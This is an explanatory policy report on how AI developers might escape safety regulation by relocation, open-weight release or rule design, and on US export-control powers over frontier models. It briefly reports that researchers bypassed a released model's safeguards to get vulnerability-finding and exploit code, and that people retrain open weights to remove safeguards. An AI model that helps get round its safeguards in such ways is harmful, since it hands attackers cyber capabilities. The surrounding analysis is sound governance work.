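# How the option to leave affects AI safety rules: relocation, open-weight copies and rival institutions

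## What it means to escape an AI rule

An AI safety regime is the set of laws, regulators and enforced commitments that govern how companies build and release advanced AI in a given place. Most such rules concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each rule has a limited scope, which may be firms based in a territory, products sold there, or models above a certain size. Exit means escaping a rule by moving outside its scope, which a company can sometimes do without changing much of what it does. The company could also obey the rule or argue for a different one.

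### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit from voice as responses to a firm, an organisation or a state getting worse. People exit by leaving, as when a customer buys another brand or a citizen emigrates. They use voice when they stay and complain, organise, vote or negotiate. For an AI company, moving a training run to another country is exit and lobbying the legislature is voice.

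Exit can strengthen voice, since a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. It can also weaken voice, because the first people to leave are often those who cared most about quality and would have complained the most. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway. Competition from lorries ought to have forced it to improve, but the shippers with the most to lose from bad service switched to the road. The managers could count on the state to cover their losses, so the railway lost its sharpest critics without coming under much financial pressure.

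Similarly, if the developers that best understand a clumsy AI rule leave, the legislators who wrote it may hear less about what is wrong with it. But unlike Hirschman's shippers, who suffered from the bad service themselves, a developer that leaves a safety regime avoids the cost of complying, while the harm the rule was meant to prevent may fall on strangers who cannot escape it by leaving. Economists call this an externality.

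Voice, which doesn't require anyone to move, accounts for most of the visible changes to American AI bills so far. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a demanding bill, in September 2024 after strong pushback from industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, traces how mandatory outside evaluation was then dropped from both California's next bill and New York's, again amid industry opposition.

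### Four things a rule can attach to

Larch, an imaginary AI developer, is a Delaware corporation with its engineers in San Francisco. It trains its models in a Texas data centre and sells access to them over the internet to customers in various places, including New York and Paris. A lawmaker who wants to regulate Larch has to choose a fact about it that triggers the duties.

The simplest option is to apply the rule to companies registered or headquartered in the territory. Larch can avoid such a rule on paper by setting up a parent company somewhere with lighter rules and transferring the models to it, while its staff stay in San Francisco. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity to fall under lighter rules without changing its substance.

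A rule can instead apply to the place where a model is trained. Changing a company's legal home on paper doesn't escape this kind of rule, because the computers have to be somewhere else. The engineers can stay where they are and run the training job over a network, so Larch could rent a data centre abroad while keeping its San Francisco office. Rules about legal home and rules about training sites both depend on location, and moving to escape such rules is an old tactic. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax.

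Sales-based rules are harder to dodge. If the duties begin when Larch offers its product in France, the location of its registered office and chips doesn't matter. Larch can escape the duties only by giving up its French customers, which means refusing sign-ups and blocking French internet addresses. It would then lose whatever it earns in that market, so governments with large markets can write such rules with some confidence.

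The last possibility is to attach duties to the model itself, usually when the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold. Moving does not change that amount, but Larch can stay under the threshold by training a smaller model that performs about as well. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 with a purported training cost of only $6 million, made this worry concrete. According to CSIS, an early version of New York's act, probably written with R1 in mind, covered "distilled" models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs. The drafters later removed that provision.

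Larch could also publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, for anyone to copy. Someone who downloads and alters them has a fork, a separately maintained version that Larch does not run, without having done the expensive training that counts under the rule.

A rule about models still has to be enforced against a person or company. A California court can do little to a developer with no staff, assets or customers in California, so in practice this trigger depends on one of the other three, even where the statute does not mention them.

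### The main regimes as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest current regime, and it is sales-based. It applies to companies outside the EU if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organisations in the EU use the output, as Gao explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. According to CSIS, the duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, increase with the amount of computation used in training. From 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), a provider needs technical documentation and a copyright policy. From 10²⁵, or if the EU's AI Office singles the model out, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure.

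These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Leaving Delaware would not exempt Larch from these duties or their enforcement.

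The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to the model and to whoever trained it. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Counting affiliates is a small defence against escaping the rule on paper, because Larch cannot get below the revenue threshold by booking its revenue in a sister company.

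California's size threshold is ten times the EU's upper one. By CSIS's count, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's threshold and around fifteen between the two as of May 2026, though Epoch has to estimate many of the models' sizes from outside the companies that built them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same size and revenue thresholds but adds a geographic condition. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". Any one of these activities meets the condition, so Larch would have to stop training, offering and running its models in the state to escape the act.

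California's law has no such clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's law is therefore more likely to survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state may burden interstate trade. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

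Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, becoming the third state with such a law and the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The trigger resembles New York's. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. Most provisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini; the engrossed text sets the start of the audits a year later. (How the three state laws differ in their demands is a matter for the section on complying everywhere.)

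Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, and executive policy has moved both against and toward regulation. An order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored government review before release, and in June settled for a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access. That scheme covers Larch only if Larch agrees to take part. A directive of 12 June instead applied according to the user's citizenship, using export controls to block access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens.

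Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but sees a chance of a federal standard.

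China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are sales-based too. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company builds for research or uses only internally. Services able to sway public opinion need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The authorities can also have foreign services that break the rules blocked. Larch would be subject to these measures only if it sought Chinese users.

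### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Most of these laws rely on a regulator being able to tell someone to fix a problem. Whether anyone can fix it depends on who holds the model's weights. The California Legislature defines a weight as a numerical parameter that is adjusted through training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A large model has billions of weights, stored together as a file. Anyone with that file, suitable hardware and ordinary software can run the model without the developer's help.

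Suppose Larch hosts its model. The weights stay on machines Larch controls, and customers send questions and get answers. Larch can watch for misuse, close an account or tighten its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. If a regulator orders a change, Larch makes it once and every user gets it. A regulator can also have the service switched off in one country while it keeps running elsewhere.

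Suppose Larch releases the same model with open weights, which anyone can download. Users run it on their own machines, where Larch can't see what they do with it. Some will retrain it to remove the safeguards and post the result. Larch can take down its download page but can't take back the copies, so an order to Larch no longer affects them.

SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including copies and modified versions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports the criticism that this requirement was technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared contains the requirement.

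The remaining requirements in California's statute apply mostly at release. The statute's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing weights requires a transparency report, just as opening a hosted service does. The act also requires large developers to describe how they secure *unreleased* weights, but this doesn't help once the weights are public. Larch must still report serious incidents involving its model, if it hears of them. But someone who alters a downloaded copy with a tiny fraction of the original computing power is not a frontier developer under the act, because the definition depends on the computing power that person has used or intends to use.

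### Whether exit is a flaw or a check

On one view, safety rules lose their force when developers can leave. A United Nations University essay argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to places with fewer restrictions, and that avoiding safety rules can then become a competitive edge. Governments that want to keep the industry then have a reason to weaken their own rules, and others respond in kind, in a race to the bottom that leaves all of them worse off. The essay warns of what could happen but gives no case of a developer that has moved for this reason.

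The opposing view is that the option to leave can help expose bad safety rules. A rule may cost a great deal without making anyone safer, or require something engineers cannot deliver. Legislators may learn this slowly or never if companies have to stay, but if companies can leave, a government with a bad rule has to explain why it is losing business to a neighbour with a better one. That pressure works best when customers notice differences in safety and care about them, and much less well when an accident would harm bystanders. CSIS also argues for variety in rules, though its argument does not depend on companies leaving. It calls the states "laboratories of democracy", in which the heaviest bills failed, more modest ones became law, and Congress can learn from both.

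The same record fits either view. CSIS also describes the most widely accepted measures as the minimum that everyone involved could agree on, which is how a race to the bottom might look early on. If the critics were right that nobody could have carried out SB 1047's shutdown duty, losing it did little harm. The loss of independent audits is harder to dismiss. California and New York both dropped a requirement for outside scrutiny under pressure, but Illinois then adopted one. Illinois could perhaps do this at little risk because its law covers models deployed in the state as well as models developed there. It can regulate developers based elsewhere, and a developer that moved its offices out of Illinois would still be covered while it had customers there.

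## When leaving pays, and when governments undercut each other

If a rule applies to a developer because of where it trains its models, the developer can escape the rule by moving, though this would not work against the Illinois law. Whether it moves depends on how much the rule costs it each year and how much moving would cost.

### A developer's sums

Suppose Texas, where Larch has its data centre, passes a strict law for models trained in the state. Leaving pays if

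years × yearly compliance saving > moving cost + lost business.

The yearly saving is the cost of complying in Texas minus the cost of complying in the new place, so a company saves less by moving somewhere that has its own rules. The moving cost covers new buildings, broken leases and replacements for engineers who won't go. Lost business comes from late products and customers who take their contracts elsewhere.

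Larch looks five years ahead and puts moving cost and lost business together at $2 billion. If leaving would save it $0.6 billion a year, the total saving is $3 billion and Larch should go. At $0.3 billion a year the saving is only $1.5 billion, and it should stay. The break-even point is $0.4 billion a year. (All these figures are invented.)

The answer depends on how many years the savings last. Over three years, even $0.6 billion a year comes to only $1.8 billion, so Larch should stay if it expects the destination to copy the Texas law in year four. Larch also pays for the move now and collects the savings later. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, the break-even saving rises from $0.4 billion to about $0.53 billion.

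The delay caused by a safety rule may cost a developer more than the paperwork. In China, a mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, according to research cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Half a year without a new product could cost a frontier developer far more than a department of compliance staff. The paperwork may also get cheaper, as Ohm (2025) writes of AI and the "vanishing costs" of compliance in *Toward Compliance Zero*. If that is right, the case for relocating will depend increasingly on how long rules delay new products.

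Under a sales-based rule, moving saves Larch nothing, so it would never recover the $2 billion cost of moving. Larch would instead compare the cost of complying in France with the profit it makes there.

### Two governments, one industry

A government may want developers to move to its country. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for the developers located there. Hosting the AI industry is worth 10 in jobs, taxes and influence. If the rules match, the countries share the industry and get 5 each. If only one country is lax, every developer goes there and it gets the whole 10. But if either country or both are lax, each suffers a harm of size h. In the table, A's result comes first.

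| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 5, 5 | −h, 10 − h |
| A is lax | 10 − h, −h | 5 − h, 5 − h |

If h is 3 and both countries start out strict, A can raise its result from 5 to 7 by going lax. B then has no industry but still suffers the harm, which leaves it at −3, so it goes lax too and recovers to 2. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going lax whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both do it. The same happens for any h below 5, because undercutting a strict neighbour brings in an extra 5 and adds harm of h.

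If h is 7, a country that undercuts a strict neighbour gets 3 instead of the 5 it gets by staying strict, so two strict countries have no reason to change. Two lax countries get −2 each, but neither gains by tightening its rules alone. If A does so, it loses its half of the industry, still suffers the full harm from B's laxity, and drops to −7. They would have to tighten together to do better.

Suppose A has to choose without knowing what B will do. Comparing the two rows of the table shows that strictness is the better choice only if A thinks the chance that B will be strict is above 5/h. That is about 71% when h is 7, 50% when h is 10, and 10% when h is 50. So a government can believe that lax rules do more harm than the industry is worth to it and still choose them, because it doesn't trust its neighbour to be strict.

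This trap depends on the assumption that one lax country is enough to cause all the harm. That seems about right for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but less so for fraud or faulty medical advice, which would grow with the number of careless developers. If each lax country added its own h, A would avoid h and give up 5 by tightening alone, so it would tighten whatever B did if h were above 5.

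The game's other assumption is that developers move to the country with looser rules. If rules apply to every model sold in a country, wherever it was developed, loosening them attracts no developers, because they must still meet the strict country's standard to sell there. Country A then gets 5 whether or not it loosens its rules, so it gains nothing by doing so. Most of the main AI laws apply to models sold or deployed in their territory, which partly avoids the danger the game describes.

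Real countries also differ in size. In *Jeux Sans Frontières* (1993), Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen modelled two governments that each set a sales tax to maximise revenue, while shoppers near the border can cross it to buy where the tax is lower. The smaller country sets the lower rate, because a cut loses it little revenue from its few residents and attracts shoppers from a much larger population next door.

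The AI game changes in the same way if A starts with 9 of the industry's 10 units and B with 1. B would gain 9 units by undercutting, but A would gain only 1. For any h between 1 and 9, only B would start a race. Once B has taken the industry, A adopts lax rules too, to win back its 9 units.

Kanbur and Keen also found that the small country loses if both adopt a common rate somewhere between their two rates, while both countries gain from a minimum rate set in that range. A small state might therefore accept a floor under AI rules when it would refuse identical ones. (A tax cut is easier to offer than a home for a frontier developer, though, which needs electricity and chips as well as a lenient statute.)

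### When the regulator can answer back

In this game, governments set their rules and companies then move in or out. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold let the government act again after companies respond. A government decides whether to regulate AI, and if it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company facing tougher enforcement can still leave the market altogether.

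A single country has four possible outcomes. The government may never regulate, because it sees little harm, enforcement would cost too much or companies have captured it. Companies may adapt their products to comply with local law. Some may comply while others evade it, leaving non-compliant products on sale. Or companies may withdraw, which protects the country's citizens from the product but also deprives them of it.

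If Larch would rather comply than lose the French market, its choice depends on whether it expects French regulators to pursue it. If it does, it complies from the start and the regulators never have to act. If it thinks they lack the staff or the will, it evades the law. Companies can therefore obey a law in one country and widely evade the same law in another. On this account, the European Commission's new enforcement powers matter even if it seldom uses them.

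In the journal article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues describe a trade-off for governments between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation, where each country insists on its own rules and companies must build separate products. Countries could tolerate some variety in their rules, agree on common ones, follow one powerful regulator (the "Brussels effect") or split into closed national markets. Lancieri and colleagues expected a good deal of splitting, with cooperation among countries that share interests.

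They made that forecast while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and they saw federal deregulation as encouraging companies to move operations to the United States. Congress dropped the ban, and three states have since passed laws on frontier models. A developer that moved to the United States to escape regulation would now have to choose its state and customers carefully.

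### The case for letting governments compete

There is an older argument in economics that competition between governments is good. It began as a response to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, who had argued that no market could settle how much to spend on public goods such as parks and policing, because people who want a park will understate how much they want it and hope that others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people reveal their preferences when they choose where to live. Parents move to the suburb with high spending on schools, while someone else prefers the one with a municipal golf course. Towns therefore don't have to rely on people to report their preferences honestly, and a town that wastes money loses residents to its neighbours.

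If this worked for AI, developers would sort themselves among safety regimes and abandon the badly designed ones. But Tiebout listed seven assumptions the model needs, including that residents can move freely and that jobs do not tie them down, because everyone lives on dividends. He acknowledged that the result gets worse as moving gets more expensive. Moving would cost Larch $2 billion, and its engineers depend on their jobs for income.

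Residents must also know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. Larch can read every AI statute, but it can't yet know how regulators will apply them, because the EU has had its enforcement powers for only a few months and New York's act has not taken effect. There are also few places with enough computing power for frontier training.

The next two assumptions limit how large towns grow. Each town has a fixed resource that determines its best size, such as a beach with room for 13,000 residents, and the town tries to attract people when it is below that size and lose them when it is above. Electricity might similarly limit how many frontier AI developers a country can host. But a national government seems unlikely to decide that it has enough of them and turn the next one away.

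The remaining assumption, that one town's services neither help nor harm people in another, matters most for AI. Tiebout gave modest examples of how it can fail: a town that sprays its elms also protects its neighbours' trees from disease, and a town with poor policing lets criminals spread to nearby towns. He accepted that where such effects are large, a higher level of government should take over some functions, as with the FBI.

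AI safety rules exist largely because of effects like these. Suppose the Texas law costs Larch $0.6 billion a year and prevents accidents that would do an average of $5 billion of damage a year. Almost all the victims would be strangers, and Larch expects that it would pay them only $0.1 billion a year in compensation. Leaving therefore saves it $0.5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion over five years, which is more than the $2 billion cost of moving. Larch leaves, and the world loses the protection of a rule that prevented more than eight times as much damage as it cost.

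Larch would also leave, for exactly the same gain, if a pointless law cost it $0.5 billion a year and prevented nothing. A legislature that judged its laws by who moved away could therefore not tell the good law from the useless one. The option to leave pressures a government only over the costs and benefits that fall on whoever leaves. If courts could make Larch pay for all the damage it caused, it would want the first law's precautions wherever it went, and its departure would be some evidence about the quality of the law.

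Tiebout's theory has problems even when applied to local governments, the case it was written for. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) gave a rigorous version in which people sort themselves into an arrangement where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This result required assumptions so special that the public goods became essentially private ones. When Bewley relaxed these assumptions in several natural ways, either no stable arrangement existed or the stable one was wasteful.

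### What Delaware shows

American company law is the best-studied case of governments competing for business. A company can incorporate in any state, even one where it has no office, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Changing states of incorporation costs very little. Most large American companies have chosen Delaware, which collected an average of 17% of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000 (Romano 2014, *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*).

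In 1974 the law professor William Cary called the competition between states to attract incorporations a race for the bottom. He argued that because managers choose where to incorporate, Delaware writes law that suits them at the shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that managers couldn't benefit from such law for long. If a state's law let them exploit investors, the company's share price would fall and raising money would get harder, until the firm failed or someone bought it and replaced its managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have reason to choose law that investors like.

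The later evidence tends to support Winter. Romano, who defends state competition, reviews eight studies of how share prices changed when companies moved their state of incorporation. All eight found gains, averaging 1.28%, though not all were clearly distinguishable from chance. That average is large for a legal formality; announcements of joint ventures and new products typically move prices by less than 1%.

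Comparisons between Delaware companies and others are less clear. Robert Daines found that Delaware firms were worth about 5% more relative to their assets. Guhan Subramanian studied later years and found a smaller difference that had faded by the end of the 1990s. The difference may exist because better companies chose Delaware.

Some scholars doubt that the states compete at all. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar pointed out that hardly any other state had tried to build a rival to Delaware's specialised court or charge comparable fees. Romano replies that states compete defensively, to keep the companies they have. A 1985 Delaware ruling alarmed company directors, and by 1987 thirty-five states had reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits. Lawmakers in several of those states said they wanted to stop local firms from leaving for Delaware. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, thinks the main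 pressure comes from Congress, which takes over the big issues or threatens to.

Even if Romano is right about all of this, it gives limited comfort about AI. Winter's mechanism works because bad company law hurts investors, who can sell their shares. Romano sees little reason to hand company law to the national government because it has no significant effects on outsiders. AI is different because an AI-assisted cyberattack can harm strangers, who have no shares to sell.

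Takeover law is a closer parallel. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The managers usually lose their jobs, so fear of investors no longer restrains them much. More than forty states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, often at the request of a single local company under attack. When Pennsylvania passed an especially severe law, share prices fell, investors pressed companies to opt out, and most listed companies did. Bystanders cannot opt out of a weak AI law in the same way.

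### Losing business without anyone moving

A strict rule can push activity abroad even if every company stays where it is. If the rule delays Larch's releases or makes its models less useful, foreign rivals may take its customers. This is called displacement, and the leaving test does not account for it.

Climate economists have tried to measure a similar effect called carbon leakage, which is the rise in emissions abroad that a climate policy causes, as a share of the cut it achieves at home. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) pooled the results of 25 studies, mostly simulations, and found average leakage of about 14%. When the policy included a carbon charge on imports, the average fell to about 6%.

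Studies of actual outcomes tend to find smaller effects. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in European manufacturing. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in a 2017 review, which Abiri cites, that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But carbon prices were low for years, and the EU gave free permits to the industries most exposed to foreign competition, so these results show only that mild rules did not drive much business away.

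AI business could shift abroad faster than cement production, because cement is heavy and expensive to ship, while a customer can switch to a foreign model in an afternoon. But a sales-based rule works rather like the charge on imports, because a foreign rival has to meet the same standard to sell in the regulated market. Larch would then be at a disadvantage only in countries without such a rule.

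I would not use the 14% figure as even a rough guide to the harm from leakage in AI. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so 14% leakage undoes 14% of the benefit. If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, a small amount of displacement could undo much more than 14% of the benefit of an AI safety rule.

### Racing a rival country

American politicians who argue that AI rules would push development elsewhere usually have China in mind. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to win was to out-innovate China, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Abiri calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it assumes that a lead in AI will last, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer on balance.

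Abiri argues against the first by pointing to how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which model gives the better answer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. I find the second figure weaker evidence, because gaps on a test shrink when everyone approaches full marks. Still, the strongest Chinese open-weight models in December 2026 are only some months behind the American frontier.

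The evidence on the second assumption is more mixed. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40% by letting companies test new products under supervision. Abiri also credits California's zero-emission mandate with helping to create Tesla. But these cases come from finance and cars, and Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be a burden, as American banks found after the 2008 financial crisis.

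On the third, Abiri argues that a country racing without safeguards builds dangerous capabilities that its adversaries soon copy or steal, so its advantage is temporary but the risk is permanent. In the two-government game, this makes the prize smaller than it looks and h larger.

Abiri concludes that countries should not race to build AI. The strongest objection is that a country does worst if it stops racing while others continue. If China builds a dangerous model anyway, the United States suffers the harm and has also given up the industry. A lead of a few months might also matter a great deal if defenders could use it to repair software before attackers had an equally capable model. Abiri accepts that racing could be rational if a one-year lead brought decisive benefits, so much of the disagreement is about what a country could do with a short lead.

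But the reply assumes that the other side is lax, and Baidu's six-month wait suggests that China's 2023 rules had some force. Beijing has felt competitive pressure too. The final version of those rules kept the draft's security assessments but dropped its general licensing requirement. An American legislator who votes for a safety law is therefore not putting the United States in the position of the table's lone strict country, facing a neighbour with no rules.

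## Whether a frontier developer can move abroad

The $2 billion estimate for Larch's move assumed that its government would let it leave. That is doubtful for a developer based in the United States. The president already has legal powers that could stop a developer from leaving, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models.

### What would have to move

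If Larch moved its head office to Paris but kept renting computers from Amazon, the US government would still have leverage over it, because Amazon has to obey American orders. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, therefore treats leaving as moving far enough to end that leverage. Larch would have to move its staff, money, weights and chips abroad, and find suppliers there willing to sell it more chips.

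| What Larch needs abroad | How Washington could stop it |
|---|---|
| Its existing chips | Refuse a licence to export them |
| Its model weights | Require a licence to send them abroad or show them to foreign staff |
| Its money | Freeze assets and block dealings with foreigners |
| New chips, cloud services and banking | Threaten suppliers and banks with losing access to American technology or business |
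| Its staff | Probably nothing stops people leaving with their own savings |

Chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on what companies may send out of the country. The president can change what these rules cover without Congress's approval. Larch would need a licence even to ship its own chips to its own building in France, because taking a controlled item abroad counts as exporting it even if no one sells it. Larch also couldn't move its chips secretly, because smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, according to Redwood, while a frontier developer would have to move millions.

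If Larch left its chips behind and tried to take only its money and models, the president could turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can use the act to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Moving abroad almost always involves transactions of this kind, such as a lease, a bank transfer or a contract with a French cloud company. Breaking either set of rules is a crime, and the rules also bind any American bank, cloud provider or shipping firm that helps, so Larch would have to organise the move more or less alone.

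Larch could also abandon everything and start again. Redwood thinks a developer that did this would lose its competitive position unless it were already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Washington could press chipmakers not to supply Larch by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Every major international bank wants to do business in the United States and would have to turn Larch away, so even paying salaries would be hard. Larch would also have to train new models to replace the ones it left behind.

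The last step in the argument is that the president would use these powers. Redwood compares a frontier developer leaving to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects the public, Congress and security officials to demand that the president stop the developer. Stopping a departure is also easier than nationalising a company, because the president cannot seize private property without Congress.

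This last step is a forecast, and is less certain than the account of the legal powers. The current administration has been fairly lenient about chip exports, so it might also be lenient about a developer leaving. Redwood answers that Nvidia's profits stay in the United States when it sells chips abroad, and that the government can halt those sales later but can hardly bring back a company that has left. That seems right for a sudden exit. But Redwood concedes that it found no good estimates of where each company's computing power is, and its argument weakens as developers use more data centres abroad.

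### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the export controls arrived. In February 2026 it refused to let the Department of War (the Pentagon) use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and War Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

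On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could no longer give foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country.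 Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign under the regulations.

Americans lost access too. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all its customers. The letter required it to shut out only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, wrongly reported that Anthropic had switched the models off only for people outside the United States.

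The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check at least part of its claim.

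On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious misuse, and computing power for government testing. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back.

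Some of these promises resemble what a safety law might require, but Congress had not passed one. The president had set up the voluntary early-access scheme only ten days before Lutnick's letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the scheme, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer deciding whether to join would have good reason to consider what happened in June.

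The episode is only indirect evidence about relocation, because Anthropic was not trying to leave the country. But it does show how fast the government can act and how readily a developer obeys. Anthropic disagreed with the order but shut down its most powerful models within hours. Under a similar order, Larch would need a licence to send its weights to a new headquarters in Vienna or to let Austrian engineers work on them.

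### Could a developer win in court?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately subjects one company to a licence requirement, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler said the letters did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Four members of Congress from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had skipped consultation and public notice that the underlying statute required.

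The order's legal basis was shaky in other ways. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order also applied to Canadians and Austrians. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

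Commerce could reply that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through remote access, by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the regulations don't apply this reasoning to ordinary software. Skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of slow and difficult extraction doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why it should make remote access to an AI model one.

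Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no court decided the matter.

These doubts would be of limited help to a departing developer, because they concern people who send questions to a model and never receive a copy of it. Larch would have to send the weights abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Export controls apply even more clearly to moving chips.

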